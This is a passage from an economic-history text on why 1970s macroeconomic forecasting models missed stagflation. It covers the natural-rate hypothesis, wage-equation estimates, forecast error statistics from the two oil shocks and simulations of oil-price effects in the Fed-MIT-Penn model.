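Edmund Phelps in 1967 and Milton Friedman in 1968 argued that the trade-off could not last. Workers care about what their pay will buy, and firms care about wages relative to the prices they charge. If everybody expects 4 percent inflation instead of none, workers will ask for raises 4 percentage points larger at any given rate of unemployment, and firms will be able to pay them. The coefficient on expected inflation in the wage equation should therefore be one.

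On this view, a government can push unemployment down with extra spending only while people underestimate inflation. Lucas later put the idea into a model of many separate markets. A seller who sees the price of his product rise cannot tell whether demand has shifted towards that product or all prices are rising, so he assumes that some of the rise is a real gain and produces more. If all prices have risen, he is no better off, and once he expects general inflation of that size, he stops responding to it.

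Unemployment then returns to what Friedman called its natural rate, at which inflation stays constant. In the example with c equal to 1, this rate is 5.5 percent. Despite its name, the natural rate depends on the labour market and can change. A government that tries to keep unemployment below it has to let inflation rise every year.

The models used past inflation as a measure of expected inflation, so modellers checked whether wages eventually rose one for one with past inflation. Economists ran simulations with most of the major models to test the natural-rate hypothesis, and according to Lucas the results uniformly went against it. He thought these tests were irrelevant because the coefficient on past inflation depends on how policy makes inflation behave.

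### What happened to the coefficient

Wachter estimated a simple wage equation on several samples of data, all starting in 1954 but ending in different years. In the equation, quarterly wage growth depends on the previous quarter's price inflation and the inverse of the previous quarter's unemployment rate, 1/U. Using the inverse means that wage growth responds more strongly to a given fall in unemployment when unemployment is already low.

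| Data up to | Coefficient on 1/U | Coefficient on past inflation |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1965 | 4.0 | 0.06 |
| End of 1968 | 5.0 | 0.07 |
| End of 1969 | 5.2 | 0.11 |
| End of 1971 | 2.6 | 0.49 |
| End of 1973 | 2.2 | 0.44 |
| Mid-1975 | 2.3 | 0.44 |

An economist working at the end of 1969 would have concluded that past inflation hardly affected wages. Adding data for 1970 and 1971 more than quadrupled the estimated effect of past inflation and halved that of unemployment. A fall in unemployment from 6 to 4 percent adds about 1.7 percentage points to yearly wage growth by the earlier estimate and about 0.9 by the later one. Adding data for the whole of the first oil shock made almost no further difference.

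The early estimates of the price term's effect on wages were low partly because inflation had varied so little in the data. Wachter pointed out that if unemployment stays close to the rate at which inflation is stable, expected inflation changes little. The price term may then look unimportant only because it has not varied enough to measure its effect. Inflation varied enough in the late 1960s and 1970 to make that measurement possible.

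An estimate of 0.49 is still only about half of what the natural-rate argument requires. But the equation includes inflation from only the previous quarter, so it leaves out any separate effect of earlier inflation, and the true total could be larger. Wachter called this equation a straw man compared with the elaborate ones that modellers actually used, though he thought surveying those would lead to essentially the same conclusion.

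Wachter disagreed with the many economists who concluded from such results that wages had stopped responding to demand and were simply following prices. Prices depend on wages and wages depend on unemployment, so past inflation already reflects the delayed effects of past unemployment. A large coefficient on past inflation may therefore show that demand affects wages slowly. Many pay contracts ran for several years, which made such delays likely. When he used a different measure of labour market tightness and let the coefficients change gradually, he found that wages responded more to demand than they had in the 1950s. He also estimated that the unemployment rate consistent with full employment had risen from between 4 and 4.5 percent in the 1950s to about 5.5 percent.

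Either explanation would have led an equation estimated in the 1960s to predict too little inflation. If expected inflation had risen and the equation gave it almost no weight, wages would grow faster than predicted at any level of unemployment. The same would happen if the labour market had become as tight at 5.5 percent unemployment as it used to be at 4.5 percent.

### The relation fails before the oil shock

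*An Empirical Assessment of "New Theories" of Inflation and Unemployment* (McNees, 1978) plots American inflation against unemployment for each year since the early 1950s. The points for the 1950s and 1960s lie fairly close to a downward-sloping curve. But inflation and unemployment both rose in 1970 and 1974, and both fell in 1972 and 1976.

The yearly figures up to 1973 show how early the change came. The unemployment rates are official, and the inflation rates are Klein's figures for growth in the GNP deflator.

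| Year | Unemployment, percent | Inflation, percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| 1967 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 1968 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 1969 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| 1970 | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| 1971 | 5.9 | 4.7 |
| 1972 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| 1973 | 4.9 | 5.6 |

In 1971, two years before the first large rise in oil prices, unemployment was more than two percentage points higher than in 1966, yet inflation was also two points higher.

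Wage growth had also stopped falling in recessions. Wachter reproduces official figures for the growth of hourly pay and benefits in the year before and the year after each business-cycle peak. Growth fell by 7.6 percentage points after the 1948 peak, 2.7 after 1953, 1.6 after 1957 and 1.3 after 1960. After the peak at the end of 1969 it rose by 0.7 points, although the government had deliberately slowed the economy to reduce inflation. Forecasters who expected inflation to fall quickly were relying on a response that had weakened with each recession since the war.

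The Wharton group's published forecasts had a related problem. Klein lists the group's year-end predictions for the GNP deflator, and those for two years ahead were too low every time from 1969 to 1973, by 1 to 5 percent of the price level. The predictions include the forecasters' adjustments, so both the equations and the forecasters' judgment underestimated inflation.

Defenders of the Phillips curve could explain most of the years that did not fit it by special circumstances. McNees mentions distorted relative wages in 1970, wage and price controls in 1972 and oil in 1974. The controls, which President Nixon imposed in August 1971 when wages and prices had not responded to slower demand, probably did hold down recorded inflation in 1972. But forecasters could make little use of an explanation that needed a different special factor every other year.

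The natural-rate hypothesis could explain 1970 and 1972 without such help, and McNees thought this was why economists came to accept it. If c is 1 and the natural rate is 5.5 percent, inflation rises whenever unemployment is below 5.5 percent and falls whenever it is above, whichever way unemployment is moving. This rule gives the right direction for inflation in every year from 1967 to 1973. In 1970 unemployment rose but was still only 4.9 percent, so inflation rose too. In 1972 unemployment fell but was still 5.6 percent, so inflation continued to fall.

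A rule is easy to fit to seven years of data when one can choose the natural rate afterwards, and the hypothesis had trouble with earlier data. Inflation was stable in the early 1960s, when unemployment was above almost any estimate of the natural rate. Assuming a higher natural rate for those years would solve this, but McNees objected that it would make 1954 and 1959 impossible to explain. The simple version, in which people expect inflation to continue roughly as it has been, also failed to explain 1973–75. The hypothesis therefore fit the years just before the oil shock better than the older Phillips curve did, but it did not give modellers a finished replacement.

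### What the equations left out

Even with the right coefficient on past inflation, a markup over labour cost would have missed much of what happened in 1973. Suppose that imported and raw materials make up a tenth of firms' costs and their price rises by 40 percent. Firms' total costs rise by 4 percent, and so do prices if firms keep the same percentage markup. An equation that contains only labour cost and demand would predict no change. Workers then seek higher pay to make up for the higher prices, so if unemployment stays at 5.5 percent the following year's inflation is 1.8 percent with c at 0.5 and 3.6 percent with c at 1. (Labour is nine-tenths of costs, so these figures are nine-tenths of 2 and 4.)

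According to the price indexes in Klein's review, farm products cost on average 41 percent more at wholesale in 1973 than in 1972, crude materials 36 percent more and imports about 16 percent more. Arab producers did not cut oil supplies until October 1973, so most of the increase had other causes, such as crop failures in the Soviet Union and the devaluation of the dollar.

Some economists already knew how to include the price of materials in their equations. In October 1970 the Federal Reserve and the SSRC held a conference on how models determined prices. The Yale economist William Nordhaus reviewed price equations in one of the published papers, and Klein cites a formula of his in which the price of output depends on wages, the cost of capital and the price of materials. But Klein thought the conference as a whole had given too little guidance on devaluation, food, fuel and other basic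 materials. A few years later, modellers had to rethink how their models determined prices.

The models also represented limits on supply crudely. An index of capacity utilisation shows how busy factories are overall, but a poor harvest or a shortage of one material can raise prices even when most industries have spare capacity. Klein recommended input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, because they let a modeller trace the effect of a rise in steel prices on the price of cars. The Brookings modellers had already started to use this approach.

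The models were also weak in their treatment of expectations. A wage equation that uses only past inflation to predict future inflation gives the same pay rises whether the government is about to fight inflation or tolerate it. The economist Phillip Cagan, whom Wachter quotes, thought wages and prices had become less responsive to recessions partly because people now believed that inflation "will not be subdued quickly". He attributed this belief to the government's commitment to full employment. If he was right, changing beliefs about policy had altered wage behaviour, but modellers who looked only at past inflation and unemployment could not have explained the change.

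Modellers were already revising their equations before the oil embargo. The Wharton group's equation for manufacturing prices had generally produced predictions that were too low, even when the group used the actual values of the explanatory variables. In April 1973 the group replaced it with an equation that gave more weight to import prices after devaluation, used a better measure of normal labour cost and let prices rise more steeply as factories approached full capacity. In tests on recent quarters, the new equation's predictions were too high.

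## The size and pattern of the forecast errors in the two oil shocks

In October 1973, during Israel's war with Egypt and Syria, Persian Gulf oil producers raised the posted price of their crude from about $3 a barrel to just over $5. Arab producers also cut their output and stopped supplying the United States. On 1 January 1974 the posted price rose again, to $11.65. The embargo ended in March, but oil remained expensive.

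The next price rise took longer. From late 1978, strikes and then a revolution cut Iran's exports. Saudi Arabia's official price rose from about $13 a barrel at the start of 1979 to $32 at the end of 1980, by which time Iraq had invaded Iran.

US inflation and unemployment rose and output fell in both oil shocks. The table gives official annual figures in percent, using revised data for output.

| Year | Consumer price inflation | Growth of real output | Unemployment |
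|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 1973 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| 1974 | 11.0 | −0.5 | 5.6 |
| 1975 | 9.1 | −0.2 | 8.5 |
| 1978 | 7.6 | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| 1979 | 11.3 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| 1980 | 13.5 | −0.3 | 7.1 |

Annual averages hide how sudden the first of these recessions was. Output drifted down for most of 1974 and then dropped steeply over the winter. Unemployment rose from 4.6 percent in October 1973 to 9 percent in May 1975. The recession of 1980 lasted only from January to July.

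### Errors up to two years ahead

In the summer of 1975, Behravesh wrote that the months after the embargo might be remembered as the lowest point in the history of economic forecasting. He cited a 1974 study by McNees, which found that forecast errors for real GNP and the price level had as much as tripled after mid-1973.

Zarnowitz measured the errors in more detail by comparing early official figures with the quarterly forecasts that Chase, DRI and four other groups made for mid-1970 to the end of 1975. These were ex ante forecasts, with add factors and a guessed price of oil. The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points. Each figure refers to the total change since the forecast was made, so an error eight quarters ahead is an error in two years' growth.

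| Quarters ahead | Real GNP, Chase | Real GNP, DRI | Price level, Chase | Price level, DRI | Nominal GNP, Chase | Nominal GNP, DRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 6.8 | 3.5 | 2.8 |

Forecasts were still useful for the next quarter, but two years ahead they were not much help to anyone planning a factory or a budget. American output normally grew by 7 or 8 percent over two years, and the forecasts of that growth were wrong by more than 5 percentage points on average.

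Forecast errors grow with the forecast horizon, but earlier studies had found that they grew less than in proportion to it. In 1970–75 they grew faster. Across the groups that forecast eight quarters ahead, the price error at that horizon was more than thirteen times the error one quarter ahead.

Nearly all the price errors also had the same sign. DRI's forecasts eight quarters ahead were too low by 6.8 points on average, which equals their mean absolute error, so practically all fourteen were too low. Chase's were too low by 5.5 points on average. Both companies were usually too optimistic about real GNP, Chase by 2.8 points on average and DRI by 4.7, though some of their forecasts were too pessimistic.

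These averages are less reliable than they look. A company that issues a two-year forecast every quarter forecasts the winter of 1974–75 repeatedly, so one recession accounts for much of the total error. The measured errors also depend on which official figures one uses. Fildes and Stekler (1999), in *The State of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, reproduce averages that McNees calculated three times for the same forecasts of 1971–76. The mean absolute error was 1.86 points for real growth and 2.02 for inflation on the data available in 1976, but 1.55 and 1.70 on the data available in 1985. Revisions to the data had reduced both errors by about a sixth.

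### When a forecast was made mattered more than who made it

Zarnowitz divided the period into four phases. From mid-1970 to early 1973 the economy recovered from a mild recession and inflation was fairly stable. During 1973 growth slowed, and prices rose much faster as materials ran short and the oil embargo began. The recession lasted from the end of 1973 to early 1975, and the economy recovered sharply over the rest of 1975.

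Forecasts made during the expansion were good, even for long horizons. They were about right on real growth and somewhat too low on inflation. Forecasts made during 1973 were much too high on growth and much too low on inflation. Forecasts made during the recession had even larger errors on growth, because forecasters repeatedly failed to predict the next fall in output and, once they recognised that output was falling, underestimated how far it would fall.

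All six groups had almost the same pattern of errors. DRI predicted growth five to eight quarters ahead more accurately than Chase for the expansion and for 1973, but less accurately for the recession and the recovery. Such differences between forecasters were small compared with the differences between phases.

Forecasters were most accurate when the quarter they were predicting belonged to the same phase as the quarter in which they were writing, and least accurate when the economy had changed direction in between. The largest growth errors were in long forecasts for the recovery of 1975, because those forecasts still included the error built up during the recession. Suppose a forecaster expects output to grow by 1 percent every quarter, but it falls by 1 percent a quarter for a year and then grows by 1 percent a quarter as predicted. The forecast of the level of output is 2 points too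 high after one quarter and about 8 points too high after four. It stays about 8 points too high even though the forecaster is now right about growth. Forecasts made in 1973 had assumed two years of growth, but output in 1975 was still below its 1973 level.

### Why nominal GNP forecasts looked acceptable

Judged on nominal GNP alone, the forecasts were respectable. Four quarters ahead, the average absolute error for Chase and DRI was under 2 points, at a time when nominal GNP was growing by about 8 percent a year. Positive and negative errors largely offset each other, so the average signed error was only about 0.1 points.

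The errors in growth and inflation had cancelled in the forecasts of nominal GNP. If a forecaster predicts real growth of 4 percent and inflation of 5 percent, the implied rise in nominal GNP is 9.2 percent, since 1.04 × 1.05 = 1.092. If output actually falls by 2 percent and prices rise by 11 percent, nominal GNP rises by 8.8 percent. The nominal GNP forecast is wrong by less than half a point, although the growth and inflation forecasts are each wrong by 6 points.

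Zarnowitz found the same offset in annual forecasts. Over 1969–76, a forecaster who overestimated growth usually underestimated inflation. The size of one error accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in the other for the Michigan model and the Council of Economic Advisers, about half for a large survey of forecasters, and a third for Wharton. In 1972 and 1975–76, forecasters instead predicted too little growth and too much inflation.

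He did not have a good explanation for this. The large models had separate equations for real demand and for prices, so there was no obvious reason for them to forecast nominal GNP better than real GNP. Two studies of 1974, from the groups that ran the Wharton and DRI models, had found that the real GNP forecasts were better, because bad price forecasts made the nominal ones worse. The pattern would make sense if forecasters predicted total spending in dollars and then had trouble dividing it between output and prices. A monetarist model such as the one at the St. Louis Fed works roughly that way.

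The errors also cancelled only partly. Over six to eight quarters, forecasters underestimated prices by more than they overestimated growth, so their forecasts of nominal GNP were too low. In forecasts made during the recession, the growth errors were larger, and the forecasts of nominal GNP were too high.

An accurate nominal forecast could be of some use to a treasury estimating tax receipts, but it was little help to a central bank in late 1973. The bank needed to know whether it faced a boom with moderate inflation or a recession with severe inflation, and forecasters were predicting something close to the boom.

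### The missed downturn

Annual forecasts of real GNP were least accurate for 1974. Forecasters of every kind began that year without predicting a serious recession. Some economists, including Samuelson, had played down turning-point errors because they were rare. Zarnowitz thought this was a mistake, and the figures support him. Of the 62 annual forecasts he examined, the eight that missed a downturn accounted for 29 percent of the total absolute error.

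Eckstein, the head of DRI, and Zarnowitz disagreed about whether forecasters could have seen the recession coming. Eckstein said that the leading indicators (statistics such as new orders, which usually turn down before output does) began to fall only in August 1974, nine months after the recession had started. Zarnowitz replied that this was true only of indicators measured in current dollars. An index based mostly on physical quantities and constant dollars had turned down in June 1973, five months before the recession began. However, he was describing the index as it stood when he wrote in the late 1970s, and forecasters in 1973 may not have had one as good.

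Inflation had partly hidden the recession. Real GNP fell for more than a year, but nominal GNP fell only in the first quarter of 1975, and only slightly. The dollar value of orders and sales kept rising at firms that were selling fewer goods.

### Forecasters without a large model

If the models were responsible for these errors, forecasters who did not rely on them should have done better. Zarnowitz's collection includes forecasts from two such groups. A group at the General Electric Company (GE) used separate econometric equations and a good deal of judgment, without solving a complete model. The American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research surveyed about fifty forecasters each quarter, most of whom combined judgment with some informal use of models. The table gives mean absolute errors four quarters ahead for 1970–75. BEA, the Commerce Department bureau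 formerly called OBE, ran the smallest of the four models.

| Forecaster | Equations in the model | Real GNP | Price level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wharton | 201 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| GE | No complete model | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Survey median | No single model | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Chase | 150 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| DRI | 718 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| BEA | 98 | 2.8 | 2.6 |

The two groups without a large model did about as well as the four with one. Wharton and GE had an advantage because they released their forecasts later in the quarter, when more data were available. The number of equations made no visible difference. DRI had more than seven times as many as BEA, but their errors were nearly the same.

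This is fairly strong evidence that forecasters in general failed in 1973–75. But the comparison is not entirely clean, because many people who forecast by judgment also looked at the models' published forecasts, and everyone worked from the same data and talked to the same colleagues. The median of fifty forecasts also has an advantage over a single forecast, because individual errors cancel. A better comparison would need forecasters who had never seen a model's results, and there can't have been many in 1973.

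By contrast, Behravesh reports that McNees's 1974 study found that forecasters who relied only on a model did worse on average after the embargo than those who used judgment alone or combined the two. The two findings are compatible because the Chase, DRI, Wharton and BEA forecasts all contained add factors, which are adjustments forecasters make to a model's equations using their own judgment. The equations alone were probably less accurate than the published record suggests, and judgment brought the forecasts back to about the level of other forecasters.

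Behravesh also had evidence that unadjusted models were weak at turning points even before the oil shock. Zarnowitz and two colleagues had run the 1969 versions of the Wharton, OBE and Fed-MIT-Penn models over earlier business cycles, using the actual values of the exogenous variables. The models made the peak or trough too small in 57 percent of cases and too large in 17 percent. They placed the turn in the right quarter only about a third of the time. A forecaster who knew that the models tended to understate peaks and troughs could have deepened every predicted recession by hand, but that would have helped only if the model had predicted a recession.

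### Forecasters against a naive rule

Zarnowitz also compared four sets of annual forecasts for 1969–76 with the naive forecast that repeats the previous year's figure. Those years include the recessions of 1970 and 1973–75. The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points.

| Variable | Survey median | Council of Economic Advisers | Michigan model | Wharton model | Naive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
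| Real GNP growth | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| Inflation | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

Forecasts of real growth beat a naive rule by a wider margin in the 1970s than in the calmer 1960s, even though the models lost their reputation in the 1970s. The Michigan model has the longest record. McNees calculated in 1992 that its average error for real growth rose from 1.0 percentage points in the 1960s to 1.4 in the 1970s. The error of a rule that projects the average growth of the previous four years rose much more, so Michigan's error fell from 71 percent of the rule's to 39 percent.

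That is a fair but limited defence of the models. Growth swung from over 5 percent to below zero and back, so a rule that repeats the past was bound to do badly. Beating that rule was no help to firms that cut production too late in 1974. The models' advantage also shrank at longer horizons. Eight quarters ahead, DRI's forecasts of real GNP in 1970–75 had a root mean square error 84 percent as large as that from assuming no growth.

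Inflation forecasts were only modestly better than the naive rule, and their errors followed a similar pattern. The naive rule's errors account for 80 percent of the variation in Wharton's inflation errors over 1969–76 and 95 percent of the variation in the survey's. As in earlier years, forecasters seem to have started from the last known rate and adjusted it only slightly, tending to adjust it in the wrong direction. Their forecasts were too low by 0.6 to 0.9 points on average, compared with 0.2 for the naive rule. Zarnowitz suspected that "a lingering faith in a simple Phillips trade-off" led forecasters to keep expecting less inflation and more growth. The survey results suggest that people without a large model shared that faith.

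### The shock of 1979–80

By 1979 forecasters had experienced one oil shock, and most model-builders had probably re-estimated their equations on data that included it. Their forecasts had also improved. In the averages that Fildes and Stekler reproduce, the mean error falls from 1.55 to 1.31 points for real growth and from 1.70 to 1.53 for inflation when the period ends in mid-1979 rather than at the end of 1976. The errors of 1977–79 must have been well below those of the early 1970s for a few extra quarters to lower the averages by this much.

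The improvement in inflation forecasts ended with the next rise in oil prices. McNees followed one prominent forecaster's predictions of consumer prices from 1971 to 1992. By far the largest errors were two long runs of underestimates, one in 1973–75 and the other in 1978–80. Whatever changes the modellers had made did not stop them from repeating the mistake. After inflation came down, the forecaster overestimated it by a large margin in 1983.

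McNees thought that forecasters' reputations probably reached their lowest point in 1979–80, because for six quarters in a row virtually all forecasts for the next quarter were wrong about whether real GNP would rise or fall. The exception was the second quarter of 1980, when everyone correctly predicted a fall but badly underestimated its size.

In the 1980 recession, the quarterly forecast errors alternated in direction and offset each other, so errors over four quarters were not especially large. McNees describes the 1980 errors as much smaller than the "enormous" ones of 1973–75.

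Revised models probably don't deserve the credit for the small errors in growth forecasts for 1980. The recession that year lasted only six months, so even a forecaster who missed it completely would not have been far out on annual growth. The recession of 1981–82, which the Federal Reserve's high interest rates produced, was long and deep, and therefore a harder test. Forecasters again greatly overestimated growth, by amounts that McNees groups with those of 1973–75. Oil prices were not rising sharply in those years, so large errors in output seem to accompany severe recessions whatever their cause, while the underestimates of inflation accompany the two oil shocks.

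### The British record

Britain had a worse decade than the United States. Retail prices rose by about 24 percent in 1975, and output fell in 1974 and 1975. In February 1973 the National Institute of Economic and Social Research published growth forecasts for the years to 1976. The British monetarist Congdon (2016) compares them with the growth rates in the official data of 2015.

| Year | Forecast, percent | Actual growth, percent | Forecast minus actual, points |
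|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 2.25 | 3.9 | −1.65 |
| 1973 | 6.25 | 8.0 | −1.75 |
| 1974 | 5.25 | −0.9 | 6.15 |
| 1975 | 5.00 | −0.2 | 5.20 |
| 1976 | 3.25 | 2.1 | 1.15 |

These forecasts implied that British output would be 10.5 percent higher in 1975 than in 1973, but it was about 1 percent lower. The Institute had underestimated the boom of 1973 and then failed to predict the slump. Measured from 1972 instead, its forecast of output in 1974 was nearly 5 percentage points too high, close to the American errors over two years.

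The Institute would have done slightly better by forecasting, for every year, the 2.25 percent growth it believed Britain had just had. That rule would have been wrong by an average of 2.9 percentage points over 1973–76, compared with 3.6 for the Institute's forecasts. It would have missed the boom of 1973 badly but come much closer than the Institute did in 1974 and 1975. This is a harsh test, because it uses a single set of forecasts that was published eight months before the oil embargo and reached three years ahead, further than those of Chase or DRI.

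Dean (1976), who worked at the Institute, reviewed its shorter-horizon forecasts of incomes, inflation and employment from 1965 to 1975. He found that it had tended to underestimate inflation in recent years, though less seriously for consumer prices than for the other variables measured in current prices. The forecasts for 1974 were particularly poor, and those for 1975 and 1976 were distinctly better. Errors had grown in absolute terms but had generally shrunk in relative terms. This resembles the American record, in which forecasters made bigger mistakes but the economy was also harder to predict.

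Congdon blames the Institute's Keynesian model, particularly the belief that the quantity of money does not matter. The British figures can't show whether he is right, because they include no monetarist forecast for comparison. In the United States, the Federal Reserve gave more weight to the money supply from 1979. In *Has Macro Forecasting Failed* (1992), Zarnowitz credits that policy with bringing inflation down, but finds that monetarist models also failed to produce forecasts reliable enough to guide policy.

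## Why the models missed stagflation

Forecasters missed stagflation partly because nobody predicted the price of oil. But a typical model of about 1970 would have missed most of it even with the correct price, because almost nothing in the model linked the price of oil to its other variables.

### An oil price rise in a model of about 1970

Suppose an economist in 1970 had foreseen the oil shock and almost tripled the price of imported oil in a forecasting model. Import prices were usually exogenous, so the economist would have entered the higher price by hand. The main price equation depended on labour cost and demand, which had not changed, so firms' prices would have stayed the same. So would consumer prices, which followed firms' prices, and wages, which followed consumer prices. Households could have bought as much as before and would not have cut their spending. If the model let buyers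 switch from imports to home-produced goods, output would even have risen slightly.

The Fed-MIT-Penn model included raw-material prices in its price equation, but their effect was small, temporary and negative. Pierce and Enzler (1974), in *The Effects of External Inflationary Shocks*, attribute this to the equation's price index, which measures value added (what firms charge minus what they pay for materials).

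Suppose consumers spend $100 on goods that contain $5 of imported oil, so $95 goes to domestic wages and profits. If the price of oil doubles and firms pass on the whole increase, consumers pay $105, foreign producers receive $10 and the domestic part is still $95. Consumer prices have risen by 5 percent, but the value-added index has not changed. If firms at first charge only $103, the domestic part shrinks to $93 and the index falls by about 2 percent. The GNP deflator works the same way. A model could therefore forecast its main price index correctly and still miss a jump in the cost of living.

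### The same price rise in the economy

Pierce and Enzler, both on the Federal Reserve's staff, modified the Fed-MIT-Penn model to include the missing effects. They considered a rise in the price of imported oil from about $3.50 to $10 a barrel and a rise in the price of domestic oil to $6.30.

They calculated that Americans would pay $16.6 billion a year more for imported oil, or 1.8 percent of their after-tax income. This would reduce spending as much as a 12 percent income tax surcharge would, a larger surcharge than the one in 1968. They assumed the oil exporters would save the money rather than spend it on American goods. Higher domestic oil prices took another 0.9 percent of households' income, although some of that returned to them as dividends.

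Wages then rise as workers try to catch up with prices. To isolate this effect, Pierce and Enzler took the wage and price equations out of the full model, kept unemployment at its actual values, and raised the price of most consumer goods and services by 1 percent relative to other prices. Annual wage growth rose by about half a percentage point, and firms passed the cost on. Seven years later, wages and prices were still rising about 0.4 points a year faster than without the shock. The effect lasted because the wage equation had a long-run coefficient of 0.99 on past inflation, whereas it would have faded with a coefficient of 0.5.

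In the full model, monetary policy affects how far this process goes. In an ordinary slump, people need less money for their purchases, so interest rates fall and help spending recover. When oil becomes expensive, people buy less but pay more for it, so they need nearly as much money as before. In the simulation, if the Fed kept the money supply on its old path, interest rates were not clearly lower until the fifth year. Alternatively, the Fed could supply enough extra money to cover the initial rise in prices.

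The table shows the effects of the oil price rise under each policy, compared with a simulation without the rise. Real GNP is in billions of 1958 dollars, unemployment in percentage points, and consumer prices in index points with 1958 as 100.

| Years after the rise | Money supply | Real GNP | Unemployment | Consumer prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unchanged | −13.4 | +0.9 | +3.0 |
| 1 | Increased | −9.6 | +0.6 | +3.0 |
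| 2 | Unchanged | −21.5 | +1.6 | +3.2 |
| 2 | Increased | −13.5 | +1.1 | +3.5 |
| 3 | Unchanged | −15.2 | +1.5 | +2.9 |
| 3 | Increased | −1.9 | +0.6 | +4.1 |

Pierce and Enzler showed that a Keynesian model could produce stagflation. With the money supply unchanged, output in their simulation was about 3 percent lower after two years, and prices and unemployment were both higher. They published these results in 1974, while the recession was still under way.

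But they had to add the shock by hand. The model did not explain the ratio of consumer prices to its main price index, so they raised that ratio by 2 percent to represent imported oil. For domestic oil they used what amounts to an add factor, adding 0.005 to the price equation in the first quarter and 0.003 in each later one. The equation is in logarithms and carries 70 percent of the previous quarter's price level into the current one, so the effect builds up to 0.003 ÷ 0.3 = 0.01, or 1 percent. Anyone who ran the model without such changes would have missed most of the effect.

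Oil explains only part of what happened. Unemployment rose by 4.4 points between October 1973 and May 1975, almost three times as much as in Pierce and Enzler's simulation. Consumer prices rose by 11 percent in 1974, but the simulated effect of oil in the first year was under 3 percent. The simulation left out the embargo, and the economy suffered several other shocks at about the same time.

### Wrong guesses about the inputs

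Ex post simulations can show how much of the error came from wrong guesses about oil and other exogenous variables. In 1978 McNees collected such simulations from five groups of model-builders. The table compares their root mean square errors for inflation four quarters ahead, in percentage points, with those of forecasts published at the time. DRI and Wharton are compared with their own published forecasts, and the other groups with the median of the quarterly survey of forecasters.

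| Model | Ex post simulation | Published forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| DRI | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Fair | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Fed-MIT-Penn | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Michigan | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Wharton | 3.6 | 1.9 |

Four of the five models did much better than the published forecasts. Wharton's did worse, even with the correct inputs, so its forecasters had probably been correcting the equations heavily by hand.

The comparison is less favourable to the models than it looks, because the groups used current versions of the models, which they had revised after the shocks and estimated on data from the same years. The simulations therefore had better equations and coefficients as well as better inputs.

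Ray Fair tested his own model more strictly. He gave it the actual values of the exogenous variables, but for each simulation he estimated the coefficients only on data that ended two quarters before it began. From 1969 to 1977, the model's error for inflation four quarters ahead was 2.0 points, compared with 2.3 for the survey. Its error for unemployment was 0.8 points, compared with 0.9 to 1.0 for published forecasts covering nearly the same years. Even this test favoured the model, because Fair had designed the model in 1974 and was still changing it in 1977.

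When the coefficients were estimated without later data, correct inputs improved the forecasts only a little. Fair's wage equation was also less accurate than a rule that predicted wages only from their past behaviour. For wages and prices, at least, the equations were probably a bigger problem than wrong guesses about oil.

### Why a good fit after the event proves little

Robert Gordon, whose equations for wages and prices were among the best known, checked how they had performed after mid-1971, when his original data ended. His price equation had a typical error of 1.0 percentage points within the original period and 2.4 points over 1971–76. Forecasters at the time had an error of only 1.6 points for the GNP deflator, even though that index was more volatile. When Gordon re-estimated the equation on data up to 1976, its error fell back to just over 1.0 points.

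His wage equation behaved similarly. Its error was 0.6 points within the original period and rose to 1.5 or 2.1 points afterwards, depending on the price index he used. When he re-estimated the equation, the error fell back to about 0.6. Someone who saw only the re-estimated equations would have thought they explained the decade well.

Modellers can easily remove an error after the event. If an equation's inflation forecast for 1974 is 5 percentage points too low, the modeller can add a variable that equals 1 in 1974 and 0 in every other year. Least squares gives this variable a coefficient of 5 and the error disappears, but the modeller has learned nothing that would help forecast inflation in 1979.

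An oil price that hardly moves for years and then jumps once is almost identical to this artificial variable. Its coefficient depends mainly on one episode, so it can absorb the effect of anything else that raised prices at the time. Such accidents could easily have occurred in McNees's comparison, which used only seven simulations for each model. Some of the models also contained special variables for the period of price controls.

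McNees measured part of the benefit of hindsight with a statistical model that predicted inflation from its own past. Over the 1970s, the model's four-quarter error was 2.1 points when he estimated it on the whole period and 2.9 points when he used only earlier data. Large models had many more coefficients and gave their builders more choices, so hindsight could have helped them more.

McNees concluded that no wage-price model from 1970 or 1971 could adequately explain the 1970s. He asked of the revised models whether economists had learned something, "or do we just think we have learned something?" Forecasters underestimated inflation again in 1978–80, but their forecasts also relied on guesses about the oil price, so they are not a clean test of the revised equations.

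### Food, fuel and materials

Lawrence Klein thought the main thing missing from the models was a supply side. In a 1976 paper he simulated the Wharton model with different shocks. A change in government spending or taxes produced the usual trade-off between inflation and unemployment, but a rise in food or fuel prices increased both. Otto Eckstein tested seven possible causes of stagflation in the DRI model: energy, farm prices, monetary policy, devaluation, fiscal policy, the introduction of price controls, and their removal. Only the energy crisis reproduced both the high inflation and the high unemployment. *Reacting to the Lucas Critique*, by Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues, recounts the work of both economists.

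Eckstein's result is weaker evidence than it seems, because in a model with a Phillips curve, looser policy raises inflation and lowers unemployment, at least for a while. A policy change in such a model can hardly make both rise at once, even if policy did cause this in the real economy. The simulations do show that oil could have caused stagflation, and that a large model could represent this once somebody added the right equations.

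Modellers had left energy out for understandable reasons. Klein later said that many people had overlooked oil because it was such a tiny part of GNP. By Pierce and Enzler's figures, American crude oil was worth about $14 billion a year at the old price, compared with more than $1,000 billion for private non-farm output. Leaving oil out did little harm while its price was steady.

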